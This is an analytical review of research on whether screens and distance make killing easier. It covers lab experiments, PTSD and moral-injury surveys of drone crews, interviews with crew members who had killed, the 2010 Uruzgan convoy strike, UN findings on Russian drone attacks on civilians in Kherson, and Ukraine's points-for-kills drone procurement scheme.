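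In the first experiment, each participant saw either only blurred photographs of partners or only clear ones, and those who saw blurred faces gave 14 cents less. In the second, each participant saw both kinds and gave the blurred partners 29 cents less. In the third, participants had a thirty-second video call with each partner before dividing the money, and partners whose faces were blurred by a live filter received 17 cents less. Across the three experiments, blurring made people about 15% more selfish.

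This fits Coeckelbergh's suggestion that a visible face makes people more reluctant to do harm. The difference was larger when people saw both kinds of face, possibly because the contrast made them notice the blur or guess what the researchers were looking for. The first experiment is less open to that objection, and its effect was smaller.

The results were much less consistent when participants had nothing to gain. In this task, they divided two dollars between the partner and the World Food Programme, which is a little like weighing one person's interests against those of many. Blurring the partner's photograph made no difference in the first experiment and increased the charity's share by 20 cents in the second. In the live calls, blurring reduced the charity's share by 23 cents, so participants gave more to a partner they could not see clearly. Köbis and colleagues say they have no convincing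 explanation. Blurring the partner's face made it easier to be selfish, but it did not reliably make people more willing to sacrifice someone for a larger cause, which is closer to killing under orders.

The blur filter is also a mild version of the graphics that Fitzsimmons and Sangha want to put on drone crews' screens. The experiments with the filter are a reason to doubt their claim that the graphics would not make killing easier, at least when the person looking at the screen has something to gain. That includes a tired crew that wants to finish its shift or a worried one that wants to protect a patrol.

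*The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (Petras, ten Oever and Jansma, 2016) tested whether seeing people from above, as drone crews usually do, changes how the brain responds to shooting someone. Thirty people looked at a virtual desert in which a soldier or a civilian appeared for one second at a time. They saw the figures either at eye level from about two metres, or from above and farther away. Fifteen were told to shoot the soldiers, and the other fifteen only to press a button when they spotted one. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

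Those who were shooting seemed more alert in the eye-level view. Their alpha waves, which tend to weaken as visual attention increases, were weaker before a figure appeared, and their brains responded more strongly about 150 milliseconds after it did. Those who were only spotting soldiers showed no reliable difference in either measure. Petras and colleagues were more interested in a later signal, at about 270 milliseconds, which other researchers have linked to conflict between competing impulses. They expected distance to reduce this signal mainly among those who were shooting. The signal was weaker in the view from above, but the drop was not reliably different between the two groups, so it may have been unrelated to the idea of killing.

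One reason could be that the comparison group did not provide the intended contrast. When Petras and colleagues interviewed the participants afterwards, even those who had only been looking for soldiers said they had been "shooting". The researchers also calculated that they would have needed 31 people in each group, about twice as many as they had, to detect an effect of the size they observed.

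The early signals are more convincing as evidence of alertness than of moral concern. The eye-level view included a handgun in the corner of the screen, and participants who were shooting heard a shot and saw the soldier fall. A person waiting to fire a gun at close range may be excited or tense without having any qualms. The participants' behaviour showed no sign of qualms either. Those who were shooting took 546 milliseconds to respond at eye level and 552 from above, and every participant made mistakes in fewer than 4% of trials.

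### From insects and small sums to people

That last figure deserves more attention than it has had, because a drone crew most needs selective restraint, the ability to kill one man and spare the child beside him. Of these experiments, only the shooting task required participants to hit some figures and spare others, and they spared the civilians about as reliably from above as from two metres. The test was easy, though, because the soldiers wore green uniforms and participants had no reason to shoot at a civilian and nothing to lose by waiting.

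The ladybug and shock experiments used a cruder measure, how much harm people would do before they stopped. More harm was always worse, and the only reason to keep feeding ladybugs into a grinder or giving shocks was to help with a study. By contrast, a crew might keep shooting out of concern for a patrol that could be left under fire if the attack stopped.

The ladybug result is also limited because most people are only slightly reluctant to kill insects, and slight reluctance is easy to change. In his doctoral thesis, *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, Webber (2014) changed only how he described the insects, and people killed fewer of them when the description gave them human qualities. The effect of a video link on killing ladybugs may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the much stronger reluctance to kill a human being. That reluctance might be too strong for a screen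 to weaken, or a screen might weaken it more, since a face and a voice hold people back from hurting a person and a ladybug has neither. The insect studies can't show which is more likely.

A loss of 14 to 29 cents is even less like a death. People can be slightly mean to a stranger without thinking they have done anything wrong, so they don't have to overcome their conscience, and a blurred face may simply have made them less generous. The experiments were also short. Köbis and colleagues' participants saw each partner for half a minute at most, whereas a Reaper crew may watch a man for weeks, so it has much more time to grow attached to him or to get used to the idea of killing him.

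Only Milgram's participants believed they were seriously hurting a human being, if they believed the shocks were real. Researchers are unlikely to repeat his full procedure. Grzyb and Dolinski stopped at 150 volts, where Milgram's learner first asked to be let out.

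## What drone crews' symptoms and interviews show about their attention

Drone crews have killed people through screens for more than twenty years, which psychologists could not ask volunteers to do. Researchers have studied these crews mostly by counting their symptoms. Some readers take a low rate of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to mean that crews are numb, and others take a high rate to mean that crews see too much. Both readings assume that people who notice the harm they do fall ill and that people who don't notice it stay well.

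### How many crew members have symptoms

The most commonly cited rate of post-traumatic stress disorder among drone crews is 4.3%. It comes from *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which used an anonymous online questionnaire that commanders emailed to Predator and Reaper crews across the United States. About half of them answered, 1,084 people in all. They rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month because of a stressful military experience. Forty-seven people had enough symptoms, in the right combination, to meet the criteria of the diagnostic manual then in use. That rate is near the bottom of the 4% to 18% range for troops returning from war in the studies that Chappelle and colleagues cite.

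The rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) describes what appears to be the same survey, with ten more respondents. It counted PTSD symptoms as high only when a person's answers added up to at least 50 points out of 85, and 1.57% of respondents reached that score.

A later survey by Chappelle's group, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), covered 715 drone personnel who had seen at least one traumatic event as it happened. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), 6.15% of them met the DSM-5 symptom criteria for PTSD. This rate is probably higher than in the earlier survey partly because the later one left out people who had seen nothing traumatic.

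The figures from medical records are lower. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared all 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served between 2003 and 2011. *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (Psychiatric News, 2013) reports that the two groups had similar adjusted rates of twelve mental health outcomes. Fewer than 1% of the drone pilots had a diagnosis of PTSD. Only the pilots of crewed aircraft were in danger, so the similar rates might mean that watching the screen does as much damage as the danger does, or that neither group talks to doctors.

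Drone pilots have a good reason not to report psychological symptoms. A mental health diagnosis takes them off flying status, and even those who recover and get a waiver often cannot fly for three months to a year. In Air Force records from 2003 to 2019, drone pilots received new mental and behavioural diagnoses at less than half the rate of people in other Air Force jobs, after adjustment for age, sex, race and deployments. The sensor operators and intelligence coordinators who work beside them had about the same overall rate as people in those other jobs, but a 32% higher rate of PTSD. Pilots and sensor operators watch the same strikes. Sensor operators may look more closely, since they aim the camera, but the difference in diagnoses could also arise because pilots pass stricter medical selection and may have more to lose from a diagnosis.

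*Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* found no probable cases of PTSD among British crews. But 30% of the crew members who answered its questionnaires had milder symptoms that were likely to affect their work, and 70% said that psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. When asked about stress at work, crew members most often mentioned the timing of their work and their shift patterns.

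*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) is by far the largest study. It used the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 worked as drone operators at some point. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the other soldiers. After adjustment for age, time since combat and other differences, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34% lower (95% confidence interval 20% to 46%). Army drones mainly scout for ground troops, though one type carries missiles, so many of these operators had probably watched killings without carrying one out.

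The operators were also 35% less likely to take a PTSD screening test. Among the soldiers who took it, operators scored about the same as everyone else, so part of the gap in diagnoses may come from who asks for help or whom doctors think of testing. Nelson and colleagues offer three explanations for the lower risk, though the records cannot show which is right. Seeing violence repeatedly on a screen may dull its impact (they cite Alston's report for this idea). The Army may select hardier people for the job, or such people may choose it. Operators may also play down their symptoms so that they can keep working.

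*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review by Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), credits Nelson's team with a PTSD rate of 8.2% within 24 months, but that figure is not in Nelson's paper. Otto and Webber found that 8.2% of Air Force drone pilots had some mental health entry in their records, including relationship problems, so the review probably cites the wrong study and the wrong condition.

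### Which events upset crews

We can learn more about crews' attention by comparing events than by comparing occupations. In the 2019 survey, the number of events in which bystanders had been killed predicted PTSD symptoms, and so did a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death. It therefore mattered to crews which people on the screen died, as it hardly would if those people meant nothing to them. Working more than fifty hours a week also raised the odds of symptoms.

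In *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues describe a patient with this kind of history, whom they call Tom. He was a Reaper sensor operator who had watched a man for several weeks before guiding a missile into his house. Someone ran out of the back, wounded, with a bulky object over his shoulder. When the crew looked more closely, they saw that the object was a small child who was not moving. Tom later had nightmares about the attack and intrusive memories of the child's body. He felt guilty and avoided birthday parties and cookouts.

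Another team interviewed 74 Predator and Reaper crew members to find what made a bad reaction more likely. Those who had seen civilian casualties were 1.91 times as likely to report one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The only other factor tested that made a clear difference was damage to things other than people, which raised the likelihood by a factor of 1.94.

The second result makes the first harder to interpret. An operator who is upset about a dead child has noticed the child, but one who is upset about a wrecked building may be thinking of the people who lived there, or of his own mistake and the inquiry that could follow. The similarity of the two figures is a reason not to read all distress after a bad strike as concern for the victims, although with so few interviewees the true figures could be far apart.

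The Air Force's most recent data, from August 2026, are about moral injury. For *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 370 drone personnel on how often they had been exposed to sixteen kinds of remote combat event. They also asked how much support the personnel got from colleagues and leaders, and whether they had witnessed wrongdoing, done wrong themselves or felt betrayed. Exposure to combat events predicted moral injury about twice as strongly as social support did. Events involving non-combatants and events for which people felt responsible had the most effect, especially on the sense of having witnessed wrongdoing. Support from leaders mattered mainly for feelings of betrayal.

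This finding may be partly circular because the two questionnaires overlap. One covers combat events involving non-combatants and the other covers events that people consider morally wrong, so someone who remembers a single terrible strike could score high on both. The overlap would be greatest for witnessing, where the researchers found the strongest link.

Even so, these results are hard to explain if crews see only blips. But crew members can be upset only about bystanders they know about, which limits all of these results. If nobody had investigated the Kabul strike, the team that overlooked the children might never have known to feel guilty. The surveys therefore suggest that crews care about the bystanders they notice, but cannot measure how many they miss.

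### Campo's interviews with people who had killed

Most surveys of drone crews mix people who have killed with people who have only watched, but Campo interviewed only people who had killed. The distinction matters because in three of the squadrons he visited, only 42% to 64% of the pilots had ever fired a weapon in combat. He spoke to 60 pilots and 51 sensor operators from thirteen squadrons, about 4% of all Predator and Reaper crew. In interviews averaging fifty minutes, he asked about each person's first strike and any later one that had provoked a strong reaction.

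Among the drone crew members, 94% reported some reaction to their first strike, and 84% said they felt mentally engaged in combat. All but three felt nervous before or during the strike, with signs such as shaking hands, sweating or a racing heart. One person's hand shook so badly that it was hard to press the buttons. Another could barely speak and needed a minute to recover before firing.

Eighty-two people (74%) had a significant emotional reaction after the first strike. Sixty-three felt proud, happy or excited, 36 felt sad, angry or upset, and 17 of them felt both. Ten said the bad feelings had lasted more than 48 hours. Seven said their feelings had disrupted their work or private life, and all seven had held no other Air Force job before working with drones.

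The good feelings often concerned the troops on the ground. Four pilots stayed euphoric for more than a day after a strike, and all four attributed it to the success of the mission or the safety of friendly soldiers. Only one of the 111 wanted to shoot more. Distress could also concern the troops rather than the people who died. One crew member said, "I felt like a complete failure because we didn't kill all those enemy," but felt much better after hearing that the missile had helped the soldiers get away.

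Campo then compared people's first strikes with strikes in which something else had happened.

| Type of strike | Reported negative emotions | Odds compared with a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| First strike, without the events below | 28% | |
| Friendly troops in danger | 53% | 3.0 |
| Collateral damage, actual or narrowly avoided | 67% | 4.1 |
| Unintended casualties, actual or narrowly avoided | 73% | 7.2 |

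The last figure is a ratio of odds, although he describes it as making a bad reaction "7.2 times more likely". In fact, 73% is only about 2.6 times 28%. He withheld the number of strikes in each group for security reasons, and the percentages would fit groups of nine to nineteen strikes, so the exact values deserve little weight. But the order is plausible and consistent with the surveys, which found danger to bystanders especially upsetting. It also supports Gregory's point that crews are strongly attached to their own side.

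In Campo's 74 interviews, people who had killed someone in high definition said the picture was more detailed or gorier, but none reported reacting differently. Everyone who had followed a target for an extended period denied feeling any personal connection to him. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Blair and House's view that a clear picture and long watching create intimacy, and with Lee's distance paradox.

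But the question may have been too demanding. Campo asked whether crew members had developed "a deep personal knowledge, or intimate connection" with the target, which is a lot to admit about an enemy. A crew member could have answered no and still remembered how many children the target had. Asking what they remembered about him would have tested their attention better than asking how close they felt.

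About 4% of the interviewees, or four or five people, had opted out of a strike to avoid killing. Half of them had tried to hide this from their superiors, so a count of open refusals would have missed them. Campo's study included only people who had killed at least once, which excluded anyone who had refused from the start. The true rate of refusal could be higher, but probably not by much, since an air force is unlikely to keep someone in the job who will never fire. The 22 people who stalled over an order that felt wrong are a much larger group, and they objected to a particular strike.

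### What people will tell a lieutenant colonel

Campo was not a neutral interviewer. He had flown F-16s, Predators and Reapers, and had most recently commanded a squadron at the Air Force Weapons School. He outranked all the sensor operators, who were enlisted. Some squadrons scheduled people to see him, while others let him walk around and ask for volunteers. He also had his own view, and ends by recommending that the Air Force teach the public how mentally engaged its crews are.

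He took notes by hand, kept the interviews anonymous and told people they could stop at any time. He thinks commanders had little chance to pick their best or worst people for the interviews, because the squadrons were so busy that he mostly saw whoever could get away for an hour.

The interviewer's rank probably affected some answers more than others. He asked crew members whether distance made them feel mentally disconnected, and how they knew that the video in front of them was not a game. Crew members who want to keep their jobs are unlikely to tell a senior officer that killing feels like a game, so their unanimous rejection of that comparison is weak evidence. The 84% figure for those who felt engaged may also be too high.

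Admissions that could embarrass the speaker are more convincing. People told Campo about refusals they had hidden from their commanders. After a first strike, one had begun to dream about choking someone to death. Another broke down and asked a chaplain whether God was "OK with what I was doing". A civilian without flying experience might not have heard these stories. If rank distorted what people said about their distress, it more likely led them to hide distress than to invent it.

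Memory is another problem, as it was in the insect-killing study. Campo's interviewees were sometimes describing strikes from years earlier. They had been able to rewatch recordings of the strikes, but had to rely on memory for how they had felt.

### Why symptoms do not measure attention

Suppose that symptoms have only two causes, danger to oneself and the harm one does or sees. Then, as a rough model:

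symptom rate = danger part + attention × moral part

The danger part is the percentage of people who would have symptoms from danger alone. The moral part is the extra percentage who would have them because of the harm, if they noticed all of it. Attention is the share of that harm, from 0 to 1, that people notice and treat as real. Suppose that 14% of infantry soldiers and 4% of drone crew members have PTSD symptoms. Those totals are within the published ranges, but the other numbers below are invented.

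| | Infantry | Drone crews |
|---|---|---|
| Crews are equally attentive | 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14% | 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4% |
| Crews are much less attentive | 4 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 14% | 0 + 0.32 × 12.5 = 4% |

In the first row, crews notice as much harm as soldiers do, and the whole ten-point gap comes from the soldiers being in danger. In the second row, crews notice less than half as much. A researcher who knows only the two totals cannot tell these situations apart. If infantry attention is 0.8, crew attention could be anything from about 0.23 to 1, depending on how much of the soldiers' 14% comes from danger. So a low rate of PTSD among drone crews is not evidence for or against a PlayStation mentality.

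People who are also in no danger would be a better comparison group. Chappelle and colleagues mention a 2010 survey of 670 drone operators in which 5% were at high risk of PTSD, compared with 2% of airmen in non-combat jobs at the same installation. Danger at work cannot easily explain that gap, so something about the job does harm some crew members.

The crews' symptoms may not come from what they see. The model leaves out tiredness, and several symptoms of PTSD are also symptoms of working nights. In the 2014 survey, almost a third of the operators who did not meet the criteria for PTSD had trouble sleeping. Those who worked more than fifty hours a week were 2.36 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who worked less. If shifts and long hours caused half of the crews' 4% rate of PTSD, only 2% would be left for the moral part, and the attention inferred in either row would be half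 as high. A quarter of the respondents had also been deployed to combat before they worked with drones, so the crews' danger part may not have been zero.

Under-reporting, by contrast, would make the estimate of attention too low. If half of the crew members with symptoms hid them, the true rate would be 8%, and attention in the second row would rise from 0.32 to 0.64. The first row would require an attention value of 1.6, which is impossible, so the moral part would have to be larger to fit the data.

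People may also fail to recognise their own symptoms. Norrholm and colleagues describe a woman they call Jane, whose job was to study footage of drone missions that had gone wrong, including some with unintended deaths. She watched the same recordings repeatedly. After three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and later she had nightmares in which she was present at the events. She also felt guilty about them, though she had only reviewed the footage. When clinicians told her that she had PTSD, she answered, "I just watched videos. I can't have PTSD." She had paid enough attention to the footage to become ill, yet she might have reported few symptoms on a questionnaire.

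Selection matters because two people can notice the same harm and one can cope with it better than the other. Among Campo's interviewees, only one of the ten former fighter and bomber pilots reacted badly to a first drone strike, compared with 12 of the 27 who had flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft. With groups this small, the difference could be chance. If it is real, the most likely reason is that the fighter and bomber pilots were better prepared, since 90% of them had felt psychologically ready to kill, but only 65% of the others had. Nothing suggests that the fighter pilots saw less on the screen.

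What happens after a strike can also affect symptoms. Crew members whose squadrons did not usually socialise after missions were more than three times as likely to report a bad emotional reaction to their first strike. Some of those squadrons may already have been unhappier. But if socialising does reduce distress, it does not change what the crew noticed while the missile was in the air.

Surveys of serving crews also miss the people who have left. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that those who go through more morally injurious events may be more likely to leave, which would make the surveys understate the harm the job does. Official removals seem too rare to have this effect. A psychologist at Creech told Campo that fewer than ten people in Air Combat Command, the main Air Force command that flies these drones, had lost their flying duties over four years because of psychological trauma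 from combat work. That is about 0.2% of its drone crews. Nobody knows how many others left when their contracts ended, or asked for a different job without saying why.

Attrition cannot be the full explanation, though. In the 2014 survey, operators with more than two years at their station were 2.63 times as likely to meet the criteria for PTSD as newer ones. If most of those who were suffering had left, long-serving operators should look unusually well. Their symptoms may come from more strikes or more night shifts, and the survey included no question about which traumatic events they had seen.

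### Operators in other wars, and a study for Congress

Nearly all of these studies are about American or British crews far from any enemy, but Israeli operators live much closer to the fighting. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli operators between April and December 2014, which included that summer's war in Gaza. Most had watched battlefield scenes, and none showed clinical PTSD. Operators with more than three years in the job scored higher than newer operators for depression (5.69 against 2.58) and stress (3.17 against 0.25), although even the higher depression score was in the normal range.

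The sample of 41 operators is small, and only 28 of them have scores on the main questionnaire about traumatic symptoms. Only eight of the junior operators have a stress score. Gal and colleagues also say that some people may have feared being recognised because the community is so small. They cite an American study by Wood and colleagues that used clinical interviews, in which misleading answers are easier to detect than on a questionnaire. It found no current cases of PTSD from remote warfare, and the most distressed crew members did not blame remote warfare for their distress.

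Ukrainian operators would make an even more useful comparison. Many fly small drones from positions near the front, where Russian forces try to find and kill them, so they see their victims as other drone crews do but are also in danger themselves. Xue and colleagues report that 21.5% of combat-exposed Ukrainian personnel had complex PTSD, a form that adds lasting problems with emotions, self-image and relationships. That figure does not separate drone operators from other troops, many of whom have been attacked by drones.

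The US Congress ordered a new study of drone crews' mental health in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Army Times reports. The Pentagon must measure PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury, and report to the armed services committees by December 2026. It must compare drone personnel with crews who fly conventional combat missions and with troops deployed in non-combat flying roles. Both groups are more like drone crews than the infantry are, so differences in danger and training should distort the comparison less. The study must also include people who analyse combat imagery or assess targets. They see much of what drone pilots see but don't fire the weapons, so including them could help separate the effect of watching a death from the effect of causing it.

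The law also lists "emotional disengagement and isolation" among the strains to examine, so the study may pick up numbness that a count of PTSD cases would miss. But the requirements that Army Times describes do not include testing what crews notice on their screens. To test this, researchers would have to show crews recorded missions and check whether they spot, for example, a child at the edge of the picture.

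## What remote crews do: restraint, mistakes and deliberate attacks

Unlike symptom counts, records of real missions show what a crew had on its screen and what it did next, but few are public. In one, a crew called off a strike because of an uncertain glimpse. In another, a crew watched a convoy of civilians for more than three hours without recognising them as civilians.

### A strike called off over a glimpse

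An article in The Conversation describes an RAF Reaper crew that was about to kill a Taliban fighter in Afghanistan. More than one intelligence source had identified him, long observation had confirmed his identity, and the crew had legal clearance. Just before the weapon's release, the sensor operator thought he saw another person enter the video frame. The pilot had seen nothing. They discussed it, still disagreed, and aborted the attack, although the rules allowed them to fire.

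The crew gave up a shot at a confirmed enemy to protect a passer-by who may not have been there, which is about as much restraint as anyone could ask for. Conscience was only part of the reason, though. One sensor operator described the considerations as "Keeping the lawyers happy, the boss happy, and letting me sleep at night", and the first two depend on the institution. Waiting probably also carried little risk, since the account mentions no friendly troops in danger. The article sets out to show that "easy" killing is a myth, so its author had a reason to pick a case that shows crews at their best.

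### The Uruzgan convoy

On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada resolved similar doubts in favor of attacking. Both Cole and colleagues and Gregory cite this attack, which took place in Uruzgan province. According to Holder, in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (2021), it was still the only armed drone operation whose details were public in 2021. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the official transcript, which the Los Angeles Times had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request.

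Before dawn, about a dozen US Special Forces soldiers and thirty Afghan soldiers and police landed at the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A gunship spotted vehicles flashing their headlights a few miles to the north. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times reconstruction, describes the people in the two SUVs and the pickup as shopkeepers, students, people seeking medical treatment and families visiting relatives. They were travelling together because they feared the Taliban.

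The gunship was running low on fuel, so the Predator took over. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners by the military, watched the same video as the crew and sent them typed messages. The pilot then radioed the soldiers' air controller, who was with the ground commander in Khod, where neither man could see the vehicles.

The controller had made up his mind about the vehicles before the Predator arrived. He said that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". The rules of engagement required evidence of hostile intent, so he asked the crew to look for weapons. Gregory's essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, from Geographical Imaginations, follows the next hours almost minute by minute. The table combines his account with the transcript excerpts in Holder and The Week.

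| Time | On the screen, or in the screeners' messages | How the crew read it | What the pilot told the ground team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two, near an SUV | Children would not be out at this hour | A possible rifle and two possible children |
| 5:40–5:41 | A scuffle at the pickup; a man helps a child into an SUV | Men are throwing somebody into the truck | "Potential use of human shields" |
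| About 6:15 | The passengers stop to pray | Praying is what the Taliban do | Eighteen people have got out and are spreading out |
| 7:10 | The vehicles are leaving, and are too far away to be flanking the soldiers | They may still be flanking | Nothing about the screeners' view |
| 7:38–7:40 | 21 men, no women, two possible children | The children look about twelve | Early teens, then only one adolescent |

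The crew's bias showed in how they reacted to the screeners' reports, not in their use of the word "possible". The pilot told investigators that he added the word whenever the crew was unsure of a screener's report, and he used it for the rifle too. But when the screeners reported a child, the sensor operator swore, demanded a still picture and said he doubted it. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles.

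After a while, almost nothing the passengers did could count in their favour. When the camera showed no weapons, the pilot said the men were hiding them under their clothes. The crew identified three rifles, but Holder reports that the passengers had none. When the controller heard that one of the passengers might be an adolescent, he replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous".

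At about 6:50, two jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from the soldiers. Nearly two hours later, two Kiowa helicopters destroyed the vehicles with missiles and rockets. Someone at the headquarters in Kandahar had measured them as 12.8 kilometres from the soldiers, though other accounts range from about 11 to 21. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four.

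### Who or what was to blame

Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation, and U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) summarises his conclusions. He found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that command posts had failed to give the ground commander proper analysis. He praised the commander's "tactical patience" but found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. The head of US forces reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior ones and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. McHale also called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

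Holder thinks McHale overlooked the controller's treatment of the children as fighters. McHale criticised the pilot for weakening the report of children, but he did not criticise the controller, whom he called "the most mature voice on the radio". He found no breach of the rules of engagement. Holder argues that everyone involved was so busy meeting the requirements for a lawful strike that nobody asked whether the passengers were insurgents. He does not think they knowingly mislabelled civilians.

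Eagerness to attack best explains why the crew resisted the reports of children. The sensor operator called the convoy a "sweet target", and one of the screeners told McHale that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way". But the crew had also been asked to look for weapons, and people who are asked to find something may see it where it isn't. The transcript doesn't fully show how much the crew wanted to attack and how much they were trying to do their assigned job well.

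Loyalty seems a better explanation for the silence at 7:10. The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a flanking force was "the most conservative call", because it kept "our guys on the ground safe". This surprised one investigator, a former brigade commander, who took "conservative" to mean not firing. The pilot was defending himself after the event, but the screeners are a useful comparison. They were also Americans watching the same video far from Afghanistan, but they had no direct contact with the soldiers and thought the vehicles were leaving. This fits Gregory's argument that crews feel closest to the people they can hear. The screeners also had a digital map and a different job, so radio contact may not fully explain the difference.

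The mistake went uncorrected because of the reporting chain. At the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar, a military lawyer, Brad Cowan, watched the video and saw no hostile act or intent. He recommended a show of force instead of an airstrike, and his commander agreed to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander never heard of this plan. To reach him, headquarters would have had to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada, have the pilot radio the controller, and wait for the ground commander to switch on a satellite phone. The ground commander insisted he had reported his own plan to attack, but officers in Kandahar denied knowing of it, and the investigators' copies of the reports stopped at 6:50.

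Information also became more alarming as people passed it on. The commander had requested aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews thought soldiers were already in a fight. One pilot believed that the team was about to be overrun and "wanted to go and help them out". At a higher headquarters in Bagram, Colonel Gus Benton pressed for a strike because he thought the convoy was getting closer. An icon on the video showed the convoy's real direction, but he admitted to investigators that he had missed the icon.

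Distance cannot explain why the crew saw fighters where the screeners saw children, because both groups were thousands of miles away. But distance did make it easier to make mistakes, since a soldier at a roadblock could have looked inside the vehicles and talked to the driver. A closer view may have saved some lives. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Kiowa crew stopped firing when it spotted brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children. By then, people had got out of the vehicles in daylight, so it is hard to tell how much the helicopter's closer position mattered.

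The strongest sign of callousness is that crew members in Nevada joked about first aid after the missiles hit, as survivors tried to help the injured. One asked how to treat "a sucking chest wound". The crew still thought they were watching enemy fighters, so the jokes show contempt for the enemy rather than indifference to children. It is unclear whether the screen encouraged that contempt, since people who fight at close range can also despise their enemies.

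Crews can even mistake the people they are trying to protect for the enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a mission to support a platoon under fire in Helmand, with the drone crew in Nevada, an analyst in Indiana and an intelligence coordinator in California. Loyalty to American troops did not prevent the mistake. The inquiry into the 2021 Kabul strike blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns" (The Intercept, 2021), and both are easy to recognise in Uruzgan.

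In 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

### Attacks on civilians in Kherson

The Uruzgan crew did not know it was watching civilians. UN investigators found that Russian forces in southern Ukraine had deliberately attacked civilians with short-range drones. The operator steers such a drone by live video and can follow a single person until it explodes.

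In May 2025, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder and the war crime of attacking civilians through drone strikes that began in July 2024. The strikes affected the city of Kherson and 16 other localities along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro River (UN Geneva, 2025). According to JURIST's *UN investigators*, the attacks targeted ambulances as well as people and killed roughly 150 civilians.

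A single strike on civilians might be a mistake, because even live video can mislead, so the Commission relied on the pattern of attacks. Its evidence included more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews, The Kyiv Independent reports. The attacks repeatedly used the same methods, which the Commission took as proof that someone had planned and directed them, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces’ drone attacks against civilians* (2025).

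By September 2025, the Commission had evidence of similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river, according to UN Ukraine's *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025). In October, it concluded that the attacks were meant to drive Ukrainians from their homes and also amounted to the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, UN News (2025) reports.

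If these findings are right, the main explanation for the attacks cannot be that operators didn't see the suffering they caused. They were much closer to their victims than a crew in Nevada would be, and the camera helped them find and follow people. A policy of attacking civilians explains the pattern better than distance or confusion does. The Commission interviewed victims, witnesses and local officials, so its findings don't establish what individual operators were thinking. Some may have believed that anyone left near the front was helping the Ukrainian army, and others may have known they were attacking civilians. If an operator turned his drone away from a cyclist, there would probably be no video of it on Telegram.

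### Points for confirmed hits

Under Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also known as ePoints, drone units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and for each weapon or vehicle they destroy. They can spend the points on more drones in a government online marketplace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August 2025, a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Units have to verify every kill with video, and the military publishes a monthly list of the units with the most points.

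The scheme has grown quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reported in April that 95% of drone units had joined. Total orders passed half a million drones in less than a year, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry has also extended the scheme to reconnaissance missions, snipers and some air defence units.

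The scheme's defenders see it mainly as a way to distribute scarce equipment. UNITED24 Media argues that effective units no longer need to raise money from the public, because they can get new supplies by proving their results. The first brigade to order through the marketplace received its drones within six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," said Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the agency that devised the scheme. If drones are scarce and some units use them much better than others, giving those units more drones could save many Ukrainian soldiers.

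Critics worry that the scheme turns war into a video game. This differs from Alston's concern about joysticks because the game-like element is the supply system, which would work the same way if the operator were standing next to his target. It also does not depend on operators feeling detached, since one who feels sick each time he kills still has a reason to kill again if his unit is running out of drones. A speaker quoted by The Independent called the result "a self-reinforcing cycle", in which killing infantry earns drones for killing more infantry.

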